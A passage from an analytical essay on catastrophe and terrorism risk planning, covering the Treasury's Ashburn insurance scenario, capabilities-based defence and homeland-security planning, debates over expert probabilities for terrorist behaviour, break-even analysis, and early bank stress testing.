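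The same act requires the Treasury to collect data from insurers every year and report to Congress every two years. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) sets out who must report. Some people would like to copy this compulsory reporting for AI developers. Nearly all insurers in the eligible lines must respond. The main exception is small insurers (those with less than $1 billion in both premiums and surplus) whose eligible premiums are below $10 million. Small insurers do not have to complete the disaster scenario, but large domestic insurers must, as must foreign insurers eligible to sell in the American market and "captives", which companies set up to insure their own risks.

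The 2026 scenario, the attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, fills about a page of the U.S. Treasury's form, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call*. Terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up over an area known as Data Center Alley, hitting eleven data centres and an electrical substation. As in Lloyd's Manhattan scenario, the damage decreases from one zone to the next, here from 100% to 50% to 25%, with some additional fire damage. Insurers are to assume that 40% of the workers they cover in the area die.

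At the same moment, the group uses malware to disable a large cloud provider throughout the United States. A quarter of its services are back after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and all after a week. The average service is down for about three days. Insurers must work out how much their policyholders would lose from the outage, allowing for those with backups elsewhere.

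Several of the assumptions settle questions that might take years to resolve in court. The government quickly certifies the attack as terrorism, and insurers cannot use any exclusion for failures of critical infrastructure. The form also leaves out ransom payments, fines and legal liability. An insurer's real loss from this attack could therefore be much smaller than the loss it reports if its exclusions held, or larger if its customers were sued.

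### What the Treasury can do with the answers

The returns show which insurers would need federal money. The Federal Insurance Office's results imply that the government would pay 48% of captives' losses in the Ashburn scenario and 26% of large domestic insurers' losses. In the previous year's scenario, the attack on Newark, captives would have received about 98% of the federal money and large domestic insurers none. These figures are useful to anyone redesigning the programme, which expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

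The total is harder to interpret. For the cyber half of the attack, the Treasury has each insurer choose the large cloud provider whose failure would cause it the greatest loss. This is a good way to find each insurer's weak point, but one insurer may have chosen Amazon and another Microsoft, while the scenario has only one provider go down. The cyber losses add up to about $12.9 billion. That is an upper limit on the insurers' combined estimates for any single provider, and the true sum could be a good deal lower. Lloyd's can add its syndicates' losses because it gives them all the same bomb in the same place, but syndicates can then avoid that place. The Treasury has made the opposite choice for the cloud, and it is difficult to see how one scenario could both find each insurer's weak point and produce losses that can be added.

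The scenario also can't show whether insurers charge the right price. The insurers that must answer it earned roughly $4.5 billion in terrorism premiums in 2025, so the Ashburn attack would cost a little over three years of premiums. Before counting any federal help, attacks on that scale would use up about a third of premiums if they came once a decade and about 3% if they came once a century. Insurers have earned as much as $77 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003. After two decades without another September 11, that looks very profitable, but a fair price could also produce such profits in the years before a catastrophe.

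The Ashburn scenario also doesn't test the programme's upper limit. The government and insurers together are liable for at most $100 billion a year, about seven times the Ashburn loss. The attacks most likely to exceed that are nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological. Property insurers can often exclude these attacks or charge more for covering them than customers will pay, but state law sets what workers' compensation must cover. In comments to the Treasury, the insurance broker Aon said that without the federal programme, a workers' compensation insurer could reduce this risk only by leaving the business.

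The Federal Insurance Office has tried adding probabilities to cyber attack scenarios. It built artificial portfolios that resembled those of real insurers and used a commercial-style risk model to simulate each of three attacks 10,000 times. The largest attack was a ransomware worm that spreads through a common operating system, which the office tested on a portfolio representing 61 insurers.

| Return period | Insured loss from the worm |
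|---|---|
| 20 years | None |
| 50 years | None |
| 100 years | $3.3 billion |
| 1,000 years | $49.2 billion |

The average annual loss was $239 million. That figure depends on how often terrorists are assumed to release such a worm, and running the model 10,000 times provides no evidence about that rate. For comparison, the office cites the WannaCry worm of 2017, which infected about 300,000 computers and cost insurers around $60 million, less than a fiftieth of the model's 100-year loss. The simulations also ignored policy exclusions and reinsurance, so they are better suited to showing that a cyber attack could trigger federal payments than to estimating how often one will.

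## 2001 to 2011: planning for attacks without knowing the target

Lloyd's prescribes a scenario of a bomb in Manhattan, and the Treasury prescribes one of an attack on Ashburn. American defence planners had long prescribed particular wars in a similar way. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), a strategy document for Congress, announced a shift from this "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one, in which planners would think more about how an adversary might fight than about who it was or where the war would start. The department had largely finished the review before September 11, and the attacks made the idea look prescient.

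*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 monograph written for the Pentagon by Paul Davis, an analyst at the RAND research institute, explained how to plan for attacks without knowing the target. Davis wrote that planners had spent nearly four decades sizing American forces against one or two very demanding wars. He called this a "trick" that worked while the Soviet Union existed, because forces that could fight the Soviets everywhere could do most other things too. In the 1990s planners planned instead for two wars, against Iraq and North Korea.

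Davis objected to the "point scenario", a single war with fixed opponents, forces and warning times, but not to thinking about particular enemies. Everyone knew that such scenarios were only illustrations, but the planning system behaved "as though the illustrative scenarios were 'the' scenarios". The scenarios were also less severe than they looked, because an enemy that assembles a huge army gives plenty of warning. A smaller enemy that attacks by surprise may be harder to stop. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also concluded that point scenarios were more at fault than planning against threats.

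### Davis's method

Capabilities-based planning means choosing, within a budget, what an organisation must be able to do across many possible threats. Davis's version starts with a long list of conflicts identified only by name, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan or an American intervention against drug lords. Because each could happen in many ways, the planner varies the alliances, the warning, each side's strategy, the size and quality of the forces, the terrain and the assumptions built into the model. Davis calls the full range of combinations the "scenario space".

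The planner then looks for difficult tasks that come up in many parts of this space. One of Davis's examples is stopping an invading army from the air within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. Simplified calculations that ignore reinforcements show how the circumstances matter. Suppose the defender has 200 aircraft, each of which destroys four armoured vehicles a day once the enemy's air defences are out of action.

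| Army's speed | Vehicles to destroy | Delay from air defences | Army's advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km a day | 1,000 | 1 day | 79 km |
| 70 km a day | 1,000 | 1 day | 158 km |
| 35 km a day | 3,000 | 1 day | 166 km |
| 35 km a day | 1,000 | 5 days | 219 km |

In the first row, air defences delay the aircraft by a day, and the aircraft then need a day and a quarter to destroy 1,000 vehicles. The army advances 79 km in that time, and only this row meets the goal. The long delay lets the army advance further than tripling the number of vehicles does. Even with 200 more aircraft, the long delay would still let the army advance 197 km. A planner who knows this will spend money on suppressing air defences quickly, whichever country invades.

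Nobody can show a defence secretary thousands of such combinations, so an analyst might pick a few as tests. Davis preferred to show the whole range of circumstances in which each force would succeed or fail. In his example of picking tests, an analyst tries three possible forces in 30 scenarios, finds that the scenarios fall into three groups, and keeps one from each group. He warned that real scenarios don't fall into groups so neatly, and that the groups depend partly on which forces the analyst is comparing. Scenarios that test today's options well could therefore be unsuitable for testing a new weapon.

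The last step is to choose what to buy within a budget. Davis illustrated this with a scorecard of invented numbers that rated each purchase on two classes of conflict, on the management of the forces, and on deterring enemies and reassuring allies. A $50 million package of small bombs raised the overall score from 5.0 to 6.2. A $2 billion package of command and intelligence systems raised it to 7.0 but came last in the ranking because it cost 40 times as much.

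The scorecard gave one class of conflict twice the weight of the other. Such weights partly reflect probabilities, since a planner who thinks a war very unlikely will presumably give it less weight. But Davis denied that probabilities could determine how much of a capability is enough. Some wars, like attacks on well-guarded nuclear sites, may be unlikely because the United States is ready for them.

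### Fifteen scenarios

The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the 2001 attacks, borrowed this approach. Its mandate came from the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/Hspd-8* (2003), in which President George W. Bush called for measurable targets for readiness against terrorism, major disasters and other emergencies. The targets had to balance the threat and size of these events against the resources needed to handle them. The directive also required states to adopt approved preparedness strategies to receive federal aid, as far as the law allowed.

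Federal officials wrote the *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) to work out what the country needed. The document defines capabilities-based planning in nearly the same words as Davis, but it has fifteen scenarios rather than the wide space of them that Davis wanted. Twelve are attacks, including an anthrax release, a "dirty bomb" and the deliberate spread of foot-and-mouth disease. The other three are pandemic influenza, an earthquake and a hurricane.

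The officials wanted the smallest number of credible scenarios that would cover the range of responses the country might need. They left out accidents at nuclear power plants, for example, partly because regulators already required detailed emergency plans for them. They generally did not fix a location, so that any city could adapt the scenarios. They stated that the intelligence agencies and the police knew of no credible, specific intelligence that anyone was planning any of the attacks in the scenarios.

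In the first scenario, terrorists smuggle in the parts of a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb, assemble it near a large city and drive it to the business district in a delivery van. The explosion causes hundreds of thousands of casualties, and 100,000 people need decontamination before they can enter shelters. Officials calculated the effects for Washington, DC, and gave enough detail for planners elsewhere to substitute their own city.

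The casualty figure is based on the assumption that nobody exposed to the fallout would shelter or leave for 96 hours, because the computer code could not track people's movements. According to the scenario, prompt advice on sheltering and evacuation would probably save the most lives. The figure is therefore closer to an estimate of casualties without a response than to a forecast, and a city could not use it alone to judge how much a better evacuation plan would help.

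### From a pandemic to a number of beds

Officials next listed nearly 4,800 tasks that these scenarios might require and grouped them into broader capabilities such as search and rescue, evacuation and mass decontamination. The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) describes 37 such capabilities. Working groups from government, business and voluntary organisations suggested how much of each the country might need.

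One example is "medical surge", the ability to treat a sudden flood of patients. The working group used the influenza scenario because it would put heavy demands on hospitals. The scenario has 733,000 people in hospital on a single day, or about 2,400 per million Americans at the time. The target was 500 beds per million people for infectious disease, beyond those that hospitals already staffed each day. The list adds two teams of staff for every 50 beds in new treatment centres.

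A metropolitan area of two million people would therefore aim for 1,000 extra beds. If it put them all in new centres, it would need 20 units of 50 beds and 40 teams of staff. On the scenario's figures, it would have about 4,900 influenza patients that day, nearly five times as many as the extra beds could hold. Hospitals could postpone routine operations to free ordinary beds for some of the others, but the target doesn't guarantee a bed for everyone.

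The starting figure also changed between versions of the scenarios. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) reproduces an earlier summary that projected 87,000 deaths and 300,000 hospital admissions for the pandemic. The later figure for one day is more than twice the earlier figure for all admissions. Both versions describe an influenza pandemic, so a planner who knew only the scenario's name could not have known which to prepare for. Davis's point about named scenarios therefore applies to diseases as well as wars.

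The calculation that leads from the pandemic to the 40 teams doesn't use the probability of a pandemic. Hospital managers can therefore test their readiness without agreeing on how likely a pandemic is, and many of the beds needed for one would also be useful after an anthrax attack.

### Which capability comes first?

Twelve of the fifteen scenarios were attacks, and the most obvious criticism is that the country suffers hurricanes far more often than terrorist attacks with nerve gas. Department of Homeland Security officials replied that terrorism dominated the list to make up for the country's relative inexperience with it. That is a good reason to rehearse attacks more often, but a weaker reason to spend more on preparing for them, since inexperience does not make an event more likely.

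The number of attack scenarios probably distorted the targets less than one might expect. The largest target for hospital beds came from influenza, a natural disease, and beds can be used for patients from any disaster. The bias matters more for specialised equipment. Six of the fifteen scenarios involve chemical or radioactive contamination and one involves a hurricane, so a city that bought the equipment needed in the most scenarios would favour decontamination showers over flood boats. It would in effect be treating the scenarios as equally likely, which nobody had claimed.

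Planners could also mistake the examples for predictions, as Davis thought defence planners had. The *National Planning Scenarios* tried to prevent this by inviting agencies to write their own scenarios and by warning that several disasters might strike at once. But the national exercise programme was also based on the same fifteen scenarios, so that agencies rehearsing the same sort of event would face similar consequences. This made their results easier to compare but drew everyone's attention to the same events. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System* described the scenarios as examples of catastrophes to which state and local agencies "are expected to be able to respond".

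The lack of likelihoods is the most serious of the three problems. If a city can afford either 100 more hospital beds or a team to decontaminate people after a chemical attack, the target list may show that it is short of both, but cannot by itself show which to fund. Davis had made the budget part of his method, whereas Homeland Security told its working groups not to let what they knew about existing resources limit their thinking about what a major disaster would require.

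The department replied that the list was a guide and "in no way" a prescription for spending. Officials were supposed to combine it with a risk analysis that considered population, important infrastructure, natural hazards and the local threat of terrorism. Under the Bush directive, federal agencies also had to consider such factors when they divided up preparedness money. This is a fair answer, but in giving it the department conceded that officials could not use the capabilities to set priorities without separately judging likelihood.

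Davis's argument about deterrence is also of little use for natural disasters. A strong army may make a war less likely, whereas extra hospital beds do not affect the chance of a natural outbreak. Planners could therefore use past frequencies without worrying that their preparations would change them.

### Frequencies return in 2011

On March 30, 2011, President Barack Obama signed *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8*, which superseded Bush's directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*. The new directive kept the "capabilities-based approach" but called for preparation against the threats that posed the greatest risk. In *Two Steps Backward*, the Heritage Foundation applauded the emphasis on capabilities but objected that the directive ignored seven years of earlier work.

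Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment, completed that year, to find the greatest risks. The department's public summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), lists 23 kinds of event: nine natural hazards, four types of accident and ten types of attack. For most of them, analysts gave low, best and high estimates of how many would occur per year and how much harm they would do. Where analysts lacked the numbers, as with severe space weather, they described the risk in words.

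They kept deaths, economic losses and four other kinds of harm separate, and compared events only to within a factor of about ten. In a hypothetical example, a flood estimated at one to three times a year is more frequent than an attack estimated at once every 50 to 500 years. But a second attack estimated at once every 100 to 1,000 years can't be ranked confidently against the first, because their ranges overlap too much.

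"Frequency" also covered estimates based on very different evidence. A working draft of the assessment's later update, *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), took its estimates for armed assaults from FBI statistics. For cyber attacks on data, the 2011 analysts had asked a group of intelligence experts for their opinions. The armed assault estimates are frequencies in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, while the cyber estimates are degrees of belief that analysts expressed in events per year.

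The assessment also did not model how terrorists change tactics when defences change. Its estimates were therefore less reliable for the attacks that had prompted the exercise than for hazards such as floods, where planners needed the least help. The full results were classified, so most local officials and outside critics could not see them. The public summary reported that many of the events could happen more than once in ten years, but this depended partly on how the events were defined. An armed assault counted if it injured one person, and a flood counted if it cost more than $100 million.

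Homeland Security kept using prescribed scenarios, offering its 23 events as a starting list for local studies called Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessments. In each study, a community picks the threats that concern it most, describes what each would do there, and uses the results to set its own targets. A coastal town can choose a hurricane without first studying a nerve gas attack, but it can also choose a mild hurricane. Because communities choose different disasters, a national official cannot simply add up the results.

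The department kept looking for a better way to rank the risks. In 2015, cyber analysts at its National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD) offered only a "scoping study", because what the public knew about cyber attacks depended on which victims had come forward. According to Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, the department asked RAND in 2016 to identify the greatest natural and man-made risks and help it set priorities. The resulting method, *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, again included measures of frequency.

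In March 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a review of national preparedness policy and the creation of a National Risk Register, which would quantify natural and malicious risks to the country's infrastructure. Quantifying the malicious risks would require accounting for attackers who adapt, whom the 2011 assessment had left out.

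## 2002 to 2023: probabilities for terrorists, and which decisions need them

When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002, it urged the department to work with the national laboratories on measuring terrorism risk, and the laboratories suggested borrowing methods from reactor safety. DHS did so for bioterrorism. In April 2004 President Bush ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years, to guide spending on research and preparedness. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, completed the first in 2006. It ranked 28 pathogens by the deaths expected from terrorists' use of each.

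Battelle used an event tree, as Rasmussen had for reactors. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a later review, the tree had 17 stages. The first was how often terrorists would attempt an attack, and later stages covered the type of target, the pathogen, the preparations and several points at which the authorities might intervene. Experts, most of them Battelle's own, gave a probability for each branch. Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path by the deaths at its end, then added up the results for each pathogen.

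The largest tree for a single pathogen had 192,928 paths. A typical path had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the same as ten successive one-in-ten chances, and might end in tens of thousands of deaths. At that probability, a path ending in 20,000 deaths would add two millionths of an expected death to the pathogen's total.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argued that this method would have dismissed the attacks of September 11. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using planes, and the product would have looked insignificant. The criticism is a little unfair, because almost any event is improbable if it is described in enough detail, and the analysts did add the probabilities of the paths together at the end. But the comparison does show what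 is odd about the small probabilities, which treat the choice of target and weapon as a matter of chance when al-Qaeda picked them because they went well together.

### Why the reviewers rejected it

DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to check the method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), said that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

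The reviewers' main objection was that experts had to supply the probability of each terrorist decision in advance. If scientists discovered that one pathogen was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the deaths on its paths in Battelle's model would go up, but the chance that terrorists choose it would stay the same, even though real terrorists might well switch to it. The reviewers wanted analysts to model what terrorists are trying to achieve and work out the probabilities from that.

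They also objected that DHS had divided every pathogen's risk by an undisclosed constant to make the published risks add up to 1. The reviewers imagined a cheap detector, about the size of a smoke alarm, that together with better emergency procedures cut the expected deaths from every pathogen by two-thirds. None of the published figures would change. Readers could use them to compare pathogens, but not to decide whether the detector was worth buying.

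Some of the criticism was about arithmetic. If each successful attack has a 90% chance of leading to another, the expected number of attacks is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement Battelle offered gave 91.

DHS (2008) rejected most of this in its response to the draft. It admitted one mathematical mistake but said the mistake had not affected the results, and it pointed out that the same panel's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". It had also polled leading risk analysts, who thought that asking experts for the probabilities of terrorist decisions was at worst debatable.

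DHS answered the main objection by saying that the intelligence analysts had thought about terrorists' aims before giving their probabilities. One member of the panel, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting that they could do this. But a probability given in 2006 reflects the defences of 2006. If the government then stockpiles a vaccine against the pathogen at the top of the list, terrorists have a reason to choose another one, and the list is out of date. Since the assessment was supposed to guide that sort of spending, I think this is a serious problem even if every expert's number was right when it was given.

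DHS had a stronger objection to the panel's proposed alternatives, which were models in which terrorists choose whatever plan best achieves their objectives. DHS called this worst-case planning because it assumes that terrorists know which plan would do the most harm, which the government's own modellers could not always predict. The panel accepted that its approach would give a conservative estimate of risk. The approach is similar to nuclear regulators' practice of prescribing an attacker.

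### The wider review of 2010

Congress had separately asked for a review of risk analysis across the whole department. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were close to the state of the art, but that none of the other models it examined were yet adequate for supporting decisions.

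Many of these methods multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence, much as security engineers do for nuclear plants. The reviewers thought the three were a sensible way to organise information, but objected to multiplying them for terrorism because a change in one affects the others. For example, new guards at one building can make another a more attractive target.

The results were also often far too precise. DHS showed the reviewers an invented example for downtown Chicago in which a security index rose from 52.48 to 68.78, and described this as a 31.06% fall in vulnerability. The reviewers thought each index could be off by 20%, in which case the second might really be lower than the first.

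The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, had avoided most of the difficulty. Its formula for most risk-based grants gave threat a weight of 20% and consequences 80%, and treated every applicant as equally vulnerable. Consequences depended mainly on population, so the agency was more or less allocating money by population. The reviewers didn't object much to this, but they wanted the agency to say so.

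The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys vaccines and drugs for use after an attack, declined to rely on the bioterrorism assessments of 2006 and 2008. DHS had sent it a document without the software or the underlying data, so its staff couldn't try different assumptions. For example, they wanted to group all the attacks that would leave people needing respiratory care, because the same preparations would help with each. They also wanted DHS to define the scenarios they should prepare for, something closer to a set of prescribed scenarios than a ranking. A DHS official said that other users, including the Department of Defense, were satisfied with the assessment.

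### An attacker who does research

In a 2010 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Barry Ezell and four co-authors, including the manager of the bioterrorism assessment, defended the use of probabilities for terrorists. They argued that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Intelligence agencies have incomplete information about terrorists, but Ezell's group still considered the agencies among the best sources, and wanted analysts to use the agencies' estimates alongside other models of terrorists' behaviour. They also saw no fundamental difference between a conditional probability for a terrorist and one for a machine.

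Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed that last claim. (Gerald Brown had sat on the 2008 panel.) Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the terrorists find out. They avoid the top two, because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two, because those probably won't work. They choose the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A different group might attempt whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

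Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, terrorists can attack one of two ports. Everyone knows that an attack on port A has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on port B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can either reduce that toll to 100,000 at one port or reduce it to 200,000 at each.

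If the terrorists want only to succeed, B is the better target, so an analyst gives it an attack probability of 100% and the defender spends everything on defending B. But the terrorists may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case they attack A, which nobody has defended.

The table shows the expected deaths under this assumption and three others. I calculated them from Brown and Cox's figures, except that in the last row I changed the terrorists' aim.

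| What the terrorists know | Defend only B | Split between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shared odds | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (they prefer A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| The shared odds and the defences, and they want the most deaths | 300,000 | 120,000 |

The analyst's advice is right in the first row and wrong in the other three. In the last row, the terrorists see that B is well defended and go to A, where they are less likely to succeed but would kill ten times as many people if they did. The analyst correctly estimated the chance of a successful attack at each port, but put expected deaths at 60,000 when the true figure is 300,000.

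Past data can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented a record of two types of attack by elite and ordinary terrorists.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as often as type A for both groups, and looks weaker in the totals only because the elite terrorists seldom tried it. A defender who has only the totals will conclude that type A is four times as likely to succeed, and will spend money on stopping it. If the new defences push everyone towards type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

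Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limitations the 2010 article had already listed. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), they answered that Ezell had not refuted any of their examples. They thought asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know might be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

Brown and Cox seem to me to have the better of the argument about spending. Their examples prove that relying on a fixed attack probability can lead to spending money in the wrong place. Ezell calls this point old, but it is still true. Invented examples can't show how often the mistake happens, though. The simple method works in the first row of the ports table, and it might also work for a small group that has no way to test its plans. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Brown and Cox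 don't object to experts' probabilities as such, and they say that analysts could model what an attacker might learn. That model would need probabilities too, such as the probability that the terrorists can find out about port B.

### The break-even probability

A defender who can't estimate the chance of an attack can still work out how high it would have to be for a protective measure to pay for itself. Suppose an attack would cost L, and a measure that costs C a year would avert a share s of that loss. If the chance of an attack is p a year, the measure saves p × s × L in an average year. It is worth buying if this is more than C, so the break-even probability is

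p* = C ÷ (s × L)

For example, a measure that costs £10 million a year and would avert 25% of a £2 billion loss would save £500 million if the attack happened. It is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 2% a year (10 ÷ 500).

People who disagree about the chance may therefore agree about the measure. If one expert says 5% and another says 20%, both should buy it. If their estimates are 0.01% and 0.1%, neither should, although they differ by a factor of ten. They need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates are on opposite sides of 2%. Brown and Cox similarly say that information has no value if it can't change a decision.

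A measure that helps with several disasters can be worth buying even if each one is less likely. If the £10 million would avert £500 million in any of four equally likely disasters, each needs only a 0.5% chance for the spending to break even. This is a good argument for the respiratory equipment that the health officials had in mind, and more generally for the capabilities that Davis wanted planners to buy.

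Attackers adapt, which makes s hard to estimate. If they switch to another company, and half of the loss that the measure averts for the buyer falls there instead, the break-even probability is still 2% for the buyer but 4% for the country. If the measure deters attackers altogether, the break-even probability is lower than the formula gives. The method therefore still requires guesses about terrorists, although a measure's effect is often easier to estimate than the probability of an attack.

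John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, made the best-known use of the method. In 2011 they asked what would justify the roughly $75 billion a year that Americans were spending on homeland security above the 2001 level. They considered an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010, which they thought might have caused $100 million in losses, and assumed that the extra spending averted 45% of such losses. The spending would then save $45 million per attack, so it would need 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day, to break even. They concluded that it was excessive.

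That number depends on the size of the attack. With the same assumptions, an attack that cost $5 trillion would need to happen only once in 30 years to reach break-even. Few people believe that terrorists would otherwise have set off four car bombs a day, but reasonable people disagree about the chance of a nuclear bomb in an American city. Somebody still has to choose a scenario for a break-even calculation, and here the answer depends almost entirely on that choice.

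### Which decisions need a probability?

The examples so far suggest a way to sort decisions by what they require.

| Decision | What it needs to know about likelihood |
|---|---|
| What to charge for insurance | A yearly rate |
| Which hazard deserves more money | Which is likelier, and roughly by how much |
| Whether prevention is worth its cost | Whether the chance is above the break-even probability |
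| Whether reserves or a response plan would cope with a named event | Nothing |
| How much to spend on coping better | Whether the chance is above the break-even probability |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. The invented firm, with £150 million in reserve, fails the test of a £500 million attack however unlikely the attack is. Backups that cost £2 million a year and would reduce the loss from the attack by £200 million would break even if the probability of the attack were 1% a year. At the original estimate of 1 in 1,000, they aren't worth buying on average, though the owners might still buy them to avoid losing the firm.

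The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a similar distinction when it criticized DHS. It thought the department's risk assessments might help officials decide how to respond to a biological attack, but were no help in judging how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats. In 2010, the National Research Council advised DHS to compare the risks of terrorism and natural disasters qualitatively rather than combine them in a single measure.

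The 2023 National Academies panel had similar doubts about overall estimates for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and gave several examples of narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given amount of radiation. An engineer can answer that with a test source and a few hundred cars, without guessing what terrorists are thinking. The panel also listed the method of setting extreme upper and lower bounds on the probability of an attack and gradually narrowing them. This works well with break-even analysis, because the analyst can stop once the whole range is above or below the threshold.

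An overall estimate also requires a much longer list of possibilities, most of which someone deciding whether to buy a detector can ignore. In the second part of the study, published in 2024, the National Academies say that a reliable analysis must, in principle, describe every way of getting from the present to the disaster. In the first part, they had already identified seven classes of scenario for nuclear war alone, without claiming that the list was complete.

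### Can a robust plan do without the odds?

There are two opposing objections to this sorting. The first is that defenders can choose how to spend money without any probabilities. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, analysts test each plan in many possible futures, look for those in which it fails, and favour plans that do reasonably well in most futures. Brown and Cox recommend a stricter related method, robust optimisation, in which the defender picks the plan whose worst expected result is least bad.

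For the two ports, defending only B leads to 342,000 expected deaths in the worst case, compared with 144,000 for splitting the money. Splitting it is therefore the robust choice, and identifying this doesn't require estimating how likely each row of the table is.

But if the terrorists know only the shared odds, splitting the money leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending B. If they can find out whether B would work, splitting leads to 36,000 fewer. If these are the only two possibilities, splitting is better on average only if the terrorists have more than a 62.5% chance of finding out. A defender who wants to minimize expected deaths and is sure that the chance is 10% would be wrong to split the money.

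Analysts also have to decide which futures to include. If they consider only terrorists who know nothing beyond the shared odds, defending B looks best. If they include every attacker they can imagine, the plan will mostly reflect the most frightening one. When they leave out a future because it seems too far-fetched, they are making a rough judgment of probability.

A robust method needs no probabilities when one plan is better than another in every future. Defending only port A would lead to more deaths than defending only port B in all four rows of the table, so the defender can rule out defending only port A without estimating any odds. This is useful, but it only shortens the list of plans.

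Bayesians raise the opposite objection, that every choice implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. A company that turns down the £10 million measure is acting as if the chance of an attack were below 2%. On this view, it might as well state that estimate so that others can challenge it. Brown and Cox admit that this logic "seems impeccable" for one person making a decision, but they doubt that it helps a defender who relies on experts, because the experts can't work out a uniquely correct probability for what an attacker will do.

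I think the Bayesians are right about spending, but the probability they can infer from a choice is usually vague. If the company turns down the measure, it may put the chance at 1.9% or at one in a million. It may also just have no money, or its managers may expect to leave before anything happens.

The objection is weaker against a test of readiness. If a hospital finds that it has 400 beds for 1,000 patients, that count doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks an epidemic is. But someone chose to test it against 1,000 patients instead of 100 or 100,000. A Bayesian can fairly ask why, and the answer "because it was severe but plausible" relies on a judgment about probability.

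## From 2007: supervisors test banks against a prescribed recession

Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks used both probability estimates and stress scenarios, and neither warned them in time.

Their main estimate was value-at-risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1 in 100. A simple way to calculate it is to work out what today's investments would have lost on each of the last 500 trading days. If the loss would have been above $40 million on exactly five of those days, the bank's value-at-risk is $40 million. The figure is the same whether the bank would have lost $41 million or $4 billion on those five days. If the 500 days were calm, the figure will be low even when the investments are dangerous.

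Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, said in a February 2009 speech that banks had fitted their models to a "golden decade" of steady growth and quiet markets. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer had described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far a price typically moves. Haldane pointed out that if losses followed a bell curve, a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe.

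Banks also ran stress tests on themselves, but with mild scenarios. Haldane described a meeting a few years earlier at which a banker explained that staff had no incentive to show their managers a severe scenario. If such a shock came, the banker said, they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Haldane thought events had proved the banker right.

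This is a good argument for having a supervisor choose the scenario. But the United States had already tried that with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. A 1992 law required their regulator to test whether they could survive ten years of heavy mortgage defaults and large changes in interest rates. The test took effect in 2002, and both companies kept passing it until the government took them over in September 2008. The Treasury eventually put in about $187 billion to keep them solvent.

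Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve, later studied what had gone wrong and found that the regulator had never updated the equations that predicted defaults, although the mortgage market had changed a great deal. Its scenario for house prices was also too mild. The whole model was a published regulation, so the regulator could change it only through formal rule-making.

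Other supervisors could easily have made the second mistake. In a 2009 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Rodrigo Alfaro and Mathias Drehmann compared real banking crises since the 1970s with simple stress scenarios based on each country's earlier economic growth. In many of the crises, output fell further than in the scenario. Many also began when the economy still looked healthy, so a supervisor who waited for signs of weakness before running a test would often have been too late.

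### The American test of 2009

By early 2009, investors doubted that the largest American banks were solvent. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, led a test of the nineteen largest. Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision there from 2009 to 2017, describes the test in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024).

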